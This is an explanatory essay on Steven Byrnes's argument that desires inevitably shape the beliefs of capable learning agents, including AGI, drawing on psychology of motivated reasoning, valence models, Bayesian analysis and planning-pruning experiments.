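# Whether desires must influence the beliefs of any capable learning agent, and what it would cost to prevent it

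## The claim and the concepts it rests on

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that is influenced by which conclusion the reasoner wants to reach. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades. Whether it is unique to humans matters for the design of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. A designer can leave the bias out if it is an accident of human evolution, but doing so will involve a tradeoff if the bias comes from the same mechanisms that make a learner capable.

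In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a mind's basic design lets its desires influence its beliefs. The post, part of his series on motivation in the brain, responds to a school of thought in evolutionary psychology which holds that people tell a self-serving story more convincingly when they believe it, so evolution favoured brains with self-serving beliefs. Byrnes thinks this is probably true "on the margin", but he suspects there is a more basic cause that a programmer writing an AGI from scratch would run into too. He writes that there is "no practical way to do it wherein desires won't impact epistemology" (how the agent comes by its beliefs), "at least to some extent".

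Byrnes qualifies the claim in three ways. He offers it as "my guess". He says "practical" because he thinks an AGI whose desires don't influence its beliefs is possible, but only by "crippling its competence", or its learning speed, or its sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. And "to some extent" sets no minimum, so an AGI whose desires slightly shifted one belief in a thousand would fit the claim. Byrnes doubts that the bias will matter very much in the end, since a smart enough AI would see the use of accurate beliefs and develop habits for getting them.

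### The parts of the agent

This report uses an example from Byrnes throughout. An engineer has designed a widget. She wants the design to work, because a flaw would embarrass her and force her to redo a lot of work. Before anyone builds it, she has to decide whether to spend an afternoon looking for ways it could fail.

The engineer's world model is the part of her that predicts what she will observe and what her actions will cause, such as whether a bracket will bend under a given load. Byrnes thinks that brains train this part by self-supervised learning, in which the model predicts incoming data and is corrected by its errors. In the *Introduction* to the valence series, he gives the example of someone who expects a ball to bounce, sees it hit the ground and stay there, and does not expect a bounce next time. Reward plays no part in this learning. If the engineer watches her bracket snap,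 her world model shifts towards predicting that similar brackets will snap, however much she hoped this one would hold.

Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they led to more reward than expected, and less likely when they led to less. Scott Alexander's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of someone who travels to Lion Country and is mauled by lions. Whatever in his brain produces plans like "go to Lion Country" ought to lose influence over what he does next.

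Many reinforcement learners also have a critic, a component that learns from past rewards to judge whether something is a good idea. In Byrnes's picture of the brain, this component scores thoughts and plans, so "thought evaluator" is a more descriptive name for it here. He calls the resulting signal valence. A thought with positive valence, such as "I could open the window right now", stays and may turn into action. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another.

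Valence in this sense differs from pleasure. Walking upstairs to fetch a sweater isn't fun, but a cold person does it because the thought of the walk includes the thought of being warm. So the thought evaluator doesn't necessarily make the engineer skip the unpleasant afternoon. The idea may appeal to her if she thinks of it as the way to a widget that holds up, but it probably won't if she thinks of it as an afternoon of finding out she was wrong.

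Byrnes concedes that even the general claim that the brain has a model-based reinforcement learning system (one with a world model that informs its decisions) is "somewhat controversial", though he thinks it shouldn't be. His claim about AGI requires only that a capable agent have something that ranks its own thoughts by how promising they look, and that this ranking determine what it thinks about next, so the claim doesn't depend on all of the neuroscience.

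### The dilemma

The argument itself sits in a footnote. Here it is as numbered premises, with the conclusion that Byrnes leaves the reader to draw:

1. Either an AI can apply the full force of its intelligence and motivation to improving its own thinking and choosing what to learn from, or it cannot.
2. If it can, it will be at least somewhat susceptible to motivated reasoning and related phenomena.
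3. If it cannot, it will never realistically do innovative science at human level or beyond.
4. Therefore, any AI that realistically does innovative science at human level or beyond will be at least somewhat susceptible to motivated reasoning.

His example of an AI that can direct itself in this way is a brain-like AGI, a future system built on the same main learning principles as the brain. His examples of AIs that cannot are GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and AIXItl, a theoretical agent that picks its actions by searching through programs within fixed limits on their length and running time.

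Byrnes writes that the argument seems "pretty watertight" to him. The conclusion does follow from the premises, but the premises themselves are less secure. He supports the premise about susceptibility with a mechanism: an agent that chooses what to look at and think about also indirectly chooses what its world model learns from. For the premise about science, he says little more than that he has "a hard time believing" the opposite, which only expresses his confidence and is rather weaker support than "watertight" suggests.

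The words "full force" also make some agents hard to classify. An agent could pick its own experiments very cleverly, but by a fixed rule that counts only how much information each one should yield and ignores what the agent hopes to find. It is not putting its full motivation into its own thinking, so it belongs in the same class as GPT-4 and AIXItl. Byrnes then has to hold that it, too, would fail at original science, though neither of his examples is much like it. If he counts it as self-directing instead, he has to explain where its motivated reasoning would come from. Most of the interesting designs probably fall between the two classes.

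The footnote also differs slightly from the sentence it supports. In the main text, Byrnes lists competence, learning speed and sample efficiency as things an agent might lose, but the dilemma in the footnote mentions only innovative science. An agent that eventually did innovative science, but needed ten times as much experience to get there, would have lost sample efficiency, and the dilemma gives no reason to expect that loss.

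### Motivated reasoning, wishful thinking and confirmation bias

Most of psychologists' vocabulary for this goes back to *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". In Kunda's account, two kinds of goal affect which beliefs and strategies people bring to a problem. People with an accuracy goal want to reach the right conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, so they use the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate. People with a directional goal want to reach a particular conclusion, so they use the ones most likely to produce it.

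Our engineer can have both goals, since she can want to know whether the widget works and also want the answer to be yes. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat the strengths of the two goals as independent. They also note that researchers now usually keep the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal dominates. Kunda had used it for reasoning driven by either goal.

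Kunda thought that people can believe what they want to only if they can put together a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. An engineer who had watched three prototypes shatter, for example, would have trouble concluding that the design was sound. In one of Kunda's experiments with Sanitioso, participants who had come to think that introversion helps academic success rated themselves as less extraverted than other participants did. But most of them were extraverts to begin with and still rated themselves as extraverts, so their wish to be introverted shifted their ratings only part of the way.

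Accuracy goals help reduce bias, though the timing seems to matter. Kunda reports experiments in which Tetlock told participants that they would have to justify their judgments to others. Telling them before they saw the evidence reduced bias, but telling them afterwards had no effect, which suggests that the bias arises while people are taking in the evidence. Kunda also found cases where wanting to be accurate made judgment worse, because people thought harder with a faulty method.

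Wishful thinking is believing something more strongly because it would be good if it were true. The term describes the resulting belief, whereas motivated reasoning describes how someone reaches a belief, and one can occur without the other. The engineer might look for reasons to trust her design and find excellent ones, so that her confidence is no higher than it should be. Crude wishful thinking is rarer than one might expect. Byrnes points out that nobody spends the day opening an empty wallet in the hope of finding it full of cash. But experiments have found subtler forms. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments in which 1,116 participants had to identify visual patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were less likely to identify the threatening patterns correctly, and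 the effect grew as the images became more ambiguous.

Confirmation bias is broader than either. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, uses the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief or hypothesis the person already has, usually without noticing. Only some of it is motivated. In a task that Wason invented in 1960, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule that produced them by proposing their own triplets. They have no reason to care what the rule is, yet many guess "successive even numbers" and then propose only triplets that fit that guess. If the real rule is "numbers increasing in size", those triplets fit it too, so the tests never reveal the mistake.

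This matters for Byrnes's claim because one-sided testing looks much the same whether or not a desire causes it. A hired inspector with no stake in a widget might test it only at the loads given on the drawing. Removing an agent's desires would not prevent this kind of testing, so finding one-sided testing in an agent would not show that desires caused it. Psychologists face the same difficulty, because people who want something to be true often believed it already, and the wish and the earlier belief predict the same behaviour. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an attempt by Celniker and Ditto (2024) to measure the two separately by asking participants whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it, then showing them a fictitious study to evaluate. Participants' earlier beliefs and their support for the policy both contributed to the bias. A critic could still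 reply that the earlier beliefs came from earlier wishes.

### Three strengths of the claim

When Byrnes writes that desires "impact epistemology", he could mean any of three things. The weakest is that desires steer inquiry by affecting which questions, evidence or thoughts the agent attends to. A stronger claim is that desires distort belief, pushing the agent's conclusions away from what the available evidence supports. The strongest is that nobody can remove this distortion without making the agent less competent.

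Steering does not entail distortion, and the clearest way to see this is the ideal Bayesian reasoner, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that updates its probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule. Theorists use Bayesian decision theory partly to work out what a rational agent would do, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Bayesianism* explains. Suppose the engineer is such a reasoner. She gives her design a 30% chance of a serious flaw. A stress test would catch a flaw 80% of the time, and would raise a false alarm on a sound design 10% of the time. If the design passes, then

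P(flaw | pass) = P(pass | flaw) × P(flaw) / P(pass) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.087.

If the widget fails the test, the probability that it has a flaw rises to about 0.77. The calculation doesn't include how badly she wants it to work.

Her desires do affect her decision whether to run the test. Suppose shipping a working widget is worth 100 to her, shipping a flawed one is worth −200, and shipping nothing is worth 0. Shipping without a test is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 on average. Testing first, and shipping only after a pass, is worth 0.63 × 100 − 0.06 × 200 = 51, so the test is worth 41 to her. If shipping a flawed widget were instead worth −10, she would ship whatever the test showed, and the test would be worth nothing to her. In both cases, her probability that the widget works is exactly what her evidence supports. Hawthorne-Madell and Goodman, in *So Good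 It Has to Be True*, describe this as the standard picture in decision theory, where rational agents keep their beliefs independent of their desires.

Borghi and Shankar, in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, summarise an argument by Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024) that people can shift their beliefs towards their wishes and still obey Bayes' rule, provided that their emotional surprises count as hidden information. This would make the picture above a little less clear, because whether such a shift is a distortion would depend on whether the feeling is evidence about the matter in hand. The engineer's unease about a bracket might well be evidence if it comes from years of handling brackets, but her dread of a long afternoon is not.

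Real engineers have limited computing power, so for them steering can turn into distortion. An engineer who never looked for flaws may later forget that she didn't look, and take knowing of none as a good sign. Some psychologists think most distortion arises this way. Hutmacher and colleagues report a suggestion by Sommer and others (2024) that people's goals cannot affect how they update their beliefs, only how they select and process information beforehand. The question is still open, but if the suggestion is right, a person can update honestly and still end up believing what they wanted to.

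Nor does the existence of distortion show that preventing it would make an agent less capable. People distort some beliefs but not others, with no obvious loss of ability where they don't. In Byrnes's example, hardly anyone engages in motivated reasoning about whether they packed an umbrella, because people who get this wrong get wet, and they learn. Motivated reasoning is more common in politics, where a false belief seldom has any immediate consequence for the person who holds it. The engineer might likewise make a habit of looking for flaws, or give the widget to a colleague who would enjoy breaking it. And if the evolutionary psychologists were right that self-deception exists to make people persuasive, a designer could remove it without affecting anything the agent needs for science.

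So the claim that preventing this influence would hamper the agent needs a separate premise, that the same machinery makes an agent good at finding things out and bends its beliefs. Byrnes casts some doubt on this premise because he expects an advanced AI to learn a "giant suite" of habits, enough to compensate for the distortions its architecture produces. If the habits worked completely and took little of the agent's time, they would remove the distortion without hampering the agent much. If they missed some cases, or used up thinking that the agent could have spent on the widget, Byrnes would still be right, at least to some extent.

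## How choosing what to look at and think about lets desires shape beliefs

Byrnes needs a single mechanism that both helps an agent find things out and biases its beliefs. He proposes the agent's control over its own attention.

Prediction errors train the world model and reward does not, so someone who opens an empty wallet sees that it is empty, however badly he wanted cash. *Valence & Beliefs* says this arrangement keeps most wishful thinking in check.

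But the world model can learn only from what reaches it, and that depends on choices that reward has trained, such as where a person looks, what he reads, whom he talks to and which thoughts he dwells on. Byrnes calls this a loophole. In his example, someone wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He can't simply decide to believe it, but he can search the internet for stories about violent socialists, read the first fifty, and avoid thinking about how he found them. If he kept that in mind, he could discount the stories. Instead, his world model learns from them just as it learns from everything else, and he ends up with a sincere belief that reward never trained directly.

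The same control operates before any evidence arrives. People know from experience that if they read a good argument against something they believe and think it over honestly, they may start to doubt. Doubt can be unpleasant, since they may lose their friends' respect or have to rebuild their understanding of a whole subject. So the idea of reading the argument becomes unpleasant too, and they probably won't read it. Byrnes remarks that people are "too good" at this kind of long-range planning. This matters for his dilemma because the foresight that helps an agent pick informative experiments also helps it predict which ones might bring bad news.

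A person might not admit to the desire behind the bias. Byrnes mentions small children who, when an adult tells them to do something without help, make a great show of being unable to do it. They want to prove that the request was unreasonable, so failing appeals to them, and they easily think of reasons why the task is impossible.

### An additive model of valence

To explain why people flinch from certain thoughts, Byrnes uses a simple model from the previous post in his series, *Valence & Normativity*. A thought is made of pieces, each piece has a valence that the brain has learned, and the valence of the whole thought is roughly their weighted sum:

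V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v is the valence of a piece of the thought and w is its weight, which depends on what the thinker is paying attention to. For instance, the thought of a teddy bear on a bed draws on the valence of that particular bear, of teddy bears in general, of things on the bed, and of fuzzy things. The brain keeps the thought if the total is positive and drops it if the total is negative.

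Someone who wants to eat a coconut but doesn't know how to open it might hold the ending "and then the coconut is open" in mind and search for a beginning that could plausibly lead to it. Most of the beginnings he tries are useless, but he keeps going because the pleasant ending stays active and adds positive valence to each attempt.

When the engineer looks for flaws in her widget, she does the same kind of search, with the ending "and then the widget fails". This ending adds negative valence to every thought along the way, so she is likely to avoid starting the search or to stop at the first excuse.

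To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "the widget fails" scores −5 and "finding flaws helps later" scores +3, each with a weight of 1. The total is −5 + 3 = −2, so she drops the thought. If she has also come to value her habit of testing plans, and this adds +4, the total becomes −5 + 3 + 4 = +2, and she continues. The widget is just as likely to have a flaw in either case, but she looks for one only in the second, and so only then can she find it and update her world model.

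The weights matter too. Even without the habit, she could have carried on by dwelling on the later payoff. If that doubled the payoff's weight, the total would be −5 + 2 × 3 = +1. Byrnes makes the same point about going to the gym, which may appeal to someone when he thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution and repel him when he thinks of the noise, the cold and the smell.

In the earlier calculation, the stress test was worth 41 to the engineer. The +3 in this illustration is her brain's rough estimate of that kind of benefit, and it is too low to outweigh the −5. If her thought evaluator had learned what finding a flaw is worth, it would have given the search a positive score from the start. So adding up valences produces a harmful bias only if the scores are wrong about what the search will bring.

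The additive model has apparent counterexamples. People who dislike traffic like the idea of avoiding it, even though that idea includes the unpleasant concept of traffic. In a June 2026 revision, Byrnes suggests that someone who plans to avoid traffic is mostly imagining clear roads. When people enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat, he thinks an innate drive overrides the brain's learned score. He now claims only that the learned score is roughly additive, and admits that he hasn't worked out all the details.

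It seems fair to object that the model rules out very little if one can always find another concept or drive to make the sum come out right. But Byrnes's larger argument depends only on the claim that an unpleasant ending usually makes the thoughts leading up to it less attractive.

The exceptions suggest a way for the engineer to find her widget's flaws. Byrnes notes that someone who can't bear to think about losing a war can think about winning it instead. Likewise, the engineer might try to design a widget that survives anything, and come across the flaws as she works.

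### Why umbrellas provoke less bias than politics

If the bias depends on wrong scores, it should be weakest where experience corrects them. Byrnes explains the difference between umbrellas and politics this way. Getting wet raises the valence of checking the bag, until people check even though they may be annoyed to find no umbrella. A voter who is wrong about a tariff gets no such correction, and he might lose friends if he doubts his side.

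Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* includes a similar idea from a commenter, Gabriel, who says he trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments. Gabriel suggests that a thought gets attention in proportion to the probability that it is right, multiplied by how good it would be if it were. On abstract questions people rarely get clear feedback about the probability, so attention depends mostly on how good it would be for the thought to be right.

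The feedback scientists get falls between the umbrella and tariff cases. A scientist who makes a bad prediction about tonight's experiment will know by morning, but can hold on to a bad theory for a whole career. An AGI that did science would presumably get the same mixture of feedback, and on this account its judgment would be least reliable about the big theoretical questions.

### Valence as an ingredient of concepts

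Byrnes also describes a route from desires to beliefs that doesn't involve choosing evidence. He thinks the brain treats valence as a sense, like hunger or balance, and that the world model learns to predict it along with sights and sounds. Concepts group things that resemble one another, so if valence is one of the features the brain compares, things a person likes will tend to end up in the same groups.

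One of his examples is a man who likes religion, dislikes Scientology, and says that Scientology isn't really a religion. To him, it doesn't seem to belong with the others. Similarly, checklists for spotting a cult never include "the group is bad", although that is a large part of what people mean by the word. The effect can persist even when someone is trying to be fair. "Talented" is a pleasant concept, so a judge who dislikes a dancer but means to judge only his dancing will still find it slightly harder to think of him as talented.

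Grouping things this way is sometimes justified, because good qualities often go together. A company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes decent tyres. Byrnes imagines a world where murderers tend to wear purple shirts. People there would come to dislike purple shirts, and their dislike would be weak but real evidence about the wearer.

Experiments on how feelings affect beliefs can be hard to interpret. In a study by Finucane and others (2000), discussed by Byrnes, people who judged a technology such as nuclear power or food preservatives to be highly beneficial tended to judge it low in risk, especially when they had to answer quickly. Reading a short passage praising a technology's benefits also tended to lower their ratings of its risks. The researchers concluded that people were consulting a general feeling about the technology. Byrnes suspects that some participants took "how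 beneficial" to mean "how good overall". If so, they answered a different question from the one the researchers intended, and their answers don't show that feelings distorted their beliefs about risk.

Gunnar Zarncke, commenting on the post, doubted that valence is an input to the world model. He thought the brain could form these groups without it, as long as the output of the part that generates thoughts fed back into that part. Something like this seems to happen, since people can observe their own thoughts after having them. He also warned that using a control signal as an input can have unexpected results, as engineers know from amplifiers.

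If Zarncke is right, a designer might be able to build an AGI without this second route. Byrnes would expect that AGI to work less well. He thinks brains build world models mainly to make decisions, and that the most useful thing to know when deciding is whether something is good or bad. But his dilemma doesn't depend on this view, because the footnote that states the dilemma appeals only to his argument about attention.

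### Anxiety and involuntary attention

If unpleasant thoughts tend to disappear, worry is hard to explain. Byrnes describes a parent whose child hasn't come home by curfew. The parent imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder, and keeps searching for ways that something terrible could have happened, although every thought is unpleasant. Byrnes accepts this as a counterexample to his claim that an appealing ending motivates a search. He doesn't want to rescue the claim by supposing that the parent secretly hopes for disaster.

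He proposes instead that some attention is involuntary, meaning that the reward-trained system doesn't control it. A bad itch is the simplest case. The sufferer can drop one thought about the itch, but the next will be about the itch too, because the signal limits which thoughts are possible. Anxiety, he thinks, limits the parent's thoughts in the same way. The brain keeps discarding unpleasant thoughts, but then it finds others or returns to the same one.

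In April 2026 he refined this account by comparing anxiety to the orienting reflex, which makes people turn towards a sudden noise. He now thinks an anxious person's attention jerks towards the feeling of anxiety, with a burst of negative valence and bodily arousal each time. In intense anxiety this might happen several times a second.

Byrnes himself says the brain has a mechanism that forces people to think about some of the things they would rather not think about. A designer could perhaps give an AGI a similar mechanism that makes it attend to possible flaws even when the thought of them is unattractive. Byrnes regards the brain's version as a crude, incomplete workaround with bad side effects. But an engineered version wouldn't necessarily have those side effects, and he doesn't show that it would.

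### Reward, lions and tax letters

Scott Alexander gave a related account in 2022, in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so if reward trained a person's visual cortex the way it trains behaviour, the cortex would learn to stop recognising lions, and the person would be eaten. Alexander concludes that reinforcement learning shapes the parts of the brain that choose actions but not the parts that work out what is there.

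Alexander then considers borderline cases. Someone who notices a yellowish blob in the corner of his eye has to turn his head to find out whether it is a lion. Turning the head is an action whose purpose is to gain information. Most people would turn, but many who suspect that they are behind on their taxes put off opening the program where they could find out. Alexander speculates that the brain handles a novel matter like taxes partly with regions that reward can train. If reward completely controlled beliefs about taxes, people could teach themselves that their taxes were done and would keep believing it despite any letter from the tax office. Even 5% control could be enough to teach them not to check.

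In Byrnes's account, reward can affect what the world model learns from, but not how it learns. Alexander thinks reward might also affect how strongly a person updates on an unwelcome fact, or whether they make excuses for it. In the terms used earlier, his account allows for distortion without the steering that leads to it in Byrnes's account.

Thagard and Kunda (1987), in *Hot Cognition*, had already built both kinds into a computer program called Motiv-PI, which added a simulated self with attributes and motives to an existing problem-solving program. In their example, the self is Sandra, who drinks coffee and wants to be healthy, and the program evaluates whether coffee causes a certain disease. It uses problem solving to work out how having the disease would help or harm her motives. If the conclusion is unwelcome, the program searches its memory for counterexamples and requires more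 evidence. If it is welcome, the program searches for support, stops when it has reached the conclusion, and requires less evidence.

The program's biased search needed little new machinery, because the original program already worked backwards from goals and could use a wanted conclusion as one. This fits Byrnes's view that steering comes with ordinary problem-solving, but the support is weak because Thagard and Kunda wrote the program to reproduce motivated reasoning. The adjustable standard of evidence was an extra mechanism, and they conceded that there was no direct support yet for the idea that people apply stricter rules to unwelcome evidence.

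A commenter called Fox objected that Alexander had misdescribed reinforcement learning, which compares actions given the agent's situation. If there is a lion, running away leads to a better result than standing still, so a bad encounter teaches the agent to run, and it has to recognise the lion to do that. When the agent can't observe the situation directly, it can use its beliefs about the situation instead, but the theory guarantees good results only if those beliefs follow Bayes' rule. An agent trained to get the most reward should therefore learn to see lions. Fox thinks people avoid tax letters because opening one hurts them more than they expect to gain from it, and because they underestimate how likely a bad letter is and what it would cost.

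Another commenter asked how AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, got over the fear of looking at parts of the map it couldn't see. Scouting may reveal an approaching army, but it also helps a player win, so training that rewards wins will tend to reward scouting too.

Alexander agreed that perfect Bayesian reasoners would behave as Fox described, but replied that brains don't seem to work that way. In his collection of comments, he recalled visiting friends while on a diet and worrying that he would eat their brownies if he saw them. He compromised by looking at the edge of the kitchen counter and avoiding the part where the brownies were most likely to be.

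Alexander's other reply is a thought experiment about an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day. A green arrow pointing up makes him feel clever and rich, and a red arrow pointing down makes him feel stupid and poor. If reward trained his vision, he should start seeing green arrows on bad days, but he doesn't. The prospect of a later reward or punishment can't be the reason, because he never sells. Alexander thinks the most likely explanation is that something protects perception from reinforcement. He also allows that reward may shape vision only through broad principles, so that a change big enough to flip the arrow would also ruin the investor's sight in other ways.

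The Bitcoin case is a good argument that reward doesn't train what people see when they look, but it is weaker evidence about whether they look. The investor could still check the price less often after a bad week. Fox's objection is more troublesome for Byrnes here. If a thought evaluator predicted long-run reward accurately, it would rate the engineer's search for flaws at its true worth, and she would search. Byrnes therefore has to hold that a realistic agent's evaluator will stay inaccurate in some areas, presumably those where feedback is slow or rare. That is plausible, and it fits the difference between umbrellas and politics. But the bias then depends on how well the agent has learned, which leaves open how small it could become.

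### People who stop planning at a large loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether 46 volunteers would follow an unpleasant line of thought when doing so would earn them more money. Each volunteer saw six boxes on a screen and moved between them with two keys. From any box, each key always led to the same next box, with the same gain or loss of money. On each trial, the experimenters put the volunteer in a random box, gave a number of moves between two and eight, and asked for the sequence that would earn the most. On half the trials, volunteers had to choose the whole sequence before making any moves.

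Eight moves allow 2⁸ = 256 sequences, too many for anyone to consider one by one. A planner can save effort by pruning, which here means he stops exploring a sequence as soon as it reaches a large loss. Sometimes this makes him miss a large gain just beyond the loss.

The experimenters varied how much pruning would lower a participant's best possible total. The largest gain was always 140, but the largest loss was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. In the 140 group, pruning would not lower the total at all, because some equally good sequence always avoided the large loss. It would lower the total more in the 100 group and most in the 70 group, where losing 70 was often the way to gain 140.

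To measure pruning, Huys and colleagues fitted a series of mathematical models to the choices. In the simplest, a volunteer explores every sequence to its end. The pruning model adds a chance of stopping, γ, after each move:

value of a move = its immediate gain or loss + (1 − γ) × value of the best continuation

The model has one γ for moves that bring a large loss and another for all other moves. A plan that loses 70 and then gains 140 is really worth 70. If, for illustration, γ after the loss is 0.2, the planner values the plan at −70 + 0.8 × 140 = 42 and still likes it. If γ is 0.6, he values it at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14 and rejects a plan that would have made him money.

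The model without pruning predicted 77% of the choices, and the best model predicted 91%. It included both values of γ and a learned attraction to boxes that had usually given high rewards. In 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. The three groups didn't differ reliably in how much they pruned, even though pruning greatly reduced one group's rewards and had no such effect on another's.

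A strong dislike of losses can lead to the same valuation as pruning. If a sequence loses 100 and then gains 140, someone who ignores the gain will value it at −100, but so will someone who considers the whole sequence and weighs the loss as though it were 240. The researchers therefore fitted models that let each volunteer weigh gains and losses differently. The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but the evidence for pruning remained after accounting for this.

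The volunteers did accept some large losses. Those in the 70 group could follow the best route through an early loss when only three moves remained, but they tended to miss the same route when it came at the end of a five-move plan, where there was more to think about.

Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, later gave the task to 30 depressed and 31 healthy people, and both groups pruned. The 2012 experiment had found more pruning in volunteers with more symptoms of mild depression, but the later one found no link with depression. It used only the largest loss, the size at which pruning had not hurt the earlier volunteers' results, so it adds little about whether people prune when doing so makes their results worse. Roiser, who worked on both experiments, reports in a seminar abstract that every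 participant in a brain-imaging version planned worse when the best route required a large loss.

These experiments are good evidence for one step in Byrnes's mechanism, because an unpleasant prospect stopped volunteers from following a line of thought that would have helped them. They had learned where the keys led, so they had the knowledge they needed but failed to use it. However, the researchers measured planning and did not show that any volunteer came to believe something false about the boxes. To explain the engineer's misplaced confidence, we also have to assume that she later forgets which possibilities she never explored.

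The bias also looks more rigid than the one Byrnes describes. Huys and colleagues call it Pavlovian, meaning a reflex that persists whatever its consequences. A thought evaluator that learned from experience should have become more tolerant of losses in the 70 group, where tolerating them gave better results, though a session of an hour and a half may have been too short for that. If pruning is a fixed reflex, an AGI's designer could leave it out, but would then need another way to narrow the search. The reflex greatly reduces the search. In one three-move example, stopping at the large loss nearly halved the number of sequences to consider and still left one of the two best.

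### Adaptation, defect or default

People may cut short unpleasant lines of thought and avoid their tax letters for reasons that would never apply to a machine. If motivated reasoning is an adaptation for persuading others, as the biologist Robert Trivers proposed, an AGI would have it only if someone built it in or if training also rewarded persuading others this way.

The online essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* argues that the need to persuade others explains only some everyday cases of motivated reasoning. It can explain why a man who keeps his partner waiting for two hours because he is enjoying a conversation then convinces himself that this was reasonable, since he'll have to defend it when he gets home. But he has nobody to persuade when he is alone at ten in the evening, playing *Civilization*, and decides that going to bed half an hour late isn't so bad. People also often invent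 excuses when an apology would have been better received, which is hard to explain if the excuses exist to win others over.

The essay proposes that motivated reasoning is a defect. It suggests that humans have an old planner that looks for whatever will feel good soon and a much newer one that considers the long term. The old planner still tries out signals to the rest of the brain and keeps the ones that lead to something pleasant, but the rest of the brain now includes the new planner. At ten o'clock, the thought "this turn isn't a natural stopping point" is a signal that keeps the game going, so the old planner keeps it.

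According to the essay, evolution hasn't had time to remove such a harmful defect. Human brains have been changing quickly, and people still differ widely in mental ability for largely genetic reasons, with no sign that the abler ones are worse off in other ways. Both facts suggest that evolution hasn't finished optimizing them. The defect would have arisen along with general long-range planning, which was useful enough to spread anyway.

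One reader pointed to gamblers who expect their next lottery ticket to win, and to competitors who overrate their chances. Neither group seems to get any short-term reward from the mistake, unless the belief itself is rewarding. Byrnes's account explains these cases more easily, because a pleasant thought can hold attention without leading to any pleasant action.

In a reply to the essay, Byrnes suggested that motivated reasoning may need no special explanation, just as nobody has to explain why humans can't fly. He argued that a planning algorithm that searches for thoughts that seem good will also discover that it can stop thinking about unpleasant possibilities. He knows of no elegant way to prevent this other than evolving a completely different algorithm, if one exists. Another commenter went further and argued that anything that controls its surroundings, even a thermostat, must in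 some sense expect to get what it is aiming for.

Alexander argues that Trivers's persuasion theory explains why self-deception would be useful, but not how a brain does it. Humans have only about 20,000 genes, most of which have basic jobs such as setting the stiffness of a kidney cell's membrane, so specifying a whole new way of handling information would be hard. Evolution could much more easily use a bias that reinforcement learning already produced. If that is what happened, reinforcement learning might explain why the bias exists, and persuasion why it is so strong in humans. An AGI could then have a milder form of the bias even if it never had to persuade anyone.

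Evidence from other animals could help decide between these explanations. Byrnes thinks that other mammals plan with the same kind of algorithm, so he should expect dogs and mice to reason in a motivated way too. The two-planner account implies that the bias is recent and mostly human. If the persuasion theory is right, the bias should appear mainly in animals that need to persuade one another. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* concedes that finding it in many other mammals would be much stronger evidence that it is adaptive, because evolution would have had far longer to remove it. But Byrnes could explain the same finding by saying that evolution never found a better algorithm. To tell whether the bias is an adaptation or a default, researchers would also want to know whether it occurs in solitary species, and in decisions that no other animal sees.

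Byrnes says he has seen no evidence either way, and asks how anyone could tell whether a mouse was engaging in motivated reasoning. One possible test would offer the mouse a signal that warns of a shock it could still escape. Looking at the signal would always help the mouse, but the experimenter could vary how often a shock was coming. If the mouse looked less often as shocks became more likely, even though looking had become more useful, it would be behaving like the man with the unopened tax letter. The experimenter would still have to rule out a simple reflex. Huys and colleagues mention that pigeons keep pecking at a light that signals food even when every peck cancels the food, which can be explained without motivated reasoning.

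## What choosing one's own evidence can and cannot do to a probability

In Byrnes's account, desires influence beliefs through the choice of what to look at and think about. But an ideal Bayesian reasoner can't expect to drift towards a favourite answer, even if it chooses its evidence with that answer in mind. This can be proved in one line of algebra.

Before her stress test, the engineer gives her design a 30% chance of a serious flaw. If she takes the two probabilities she might end up with, 0.087 after a pass and 0.774 after a failure, and weights each by how likely that result is, she gets

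0.69 × 0.087 + 0.31 × 0.774 ≈ 0.30,

which is the probability she started with. The same holds for any hypothesis H and any test with possible results e:

Σ P(e) × P(H | e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

This is usually called conservation of expected evidence. If she expected a test to make her more confident on average, she would already have a reason to be more confident, and an ideal reasoner would make that change before running the test. The equation holds for every test she could run, so it holds for the one she picks, whatever her motive. It also holds for a plan in which each result determines the next test.

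Her motives can still affect what news she is likely to get. Suppose she wants reassurance and picks a weak test that catches a flaw only 5% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The design will pass with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.985, so she can be nearly certain of good news. But a pass raises her probability that the design is sound only from 0.70 to 0.711, and in the remaining 1.5% of cases she learns for certain that it has a flaw. Her desire has influenced her choice of test, and she knows less than she would have after the stress test. It hasn't distorted her belief, since 0.711 is the right probability after a pass on such a weak test.

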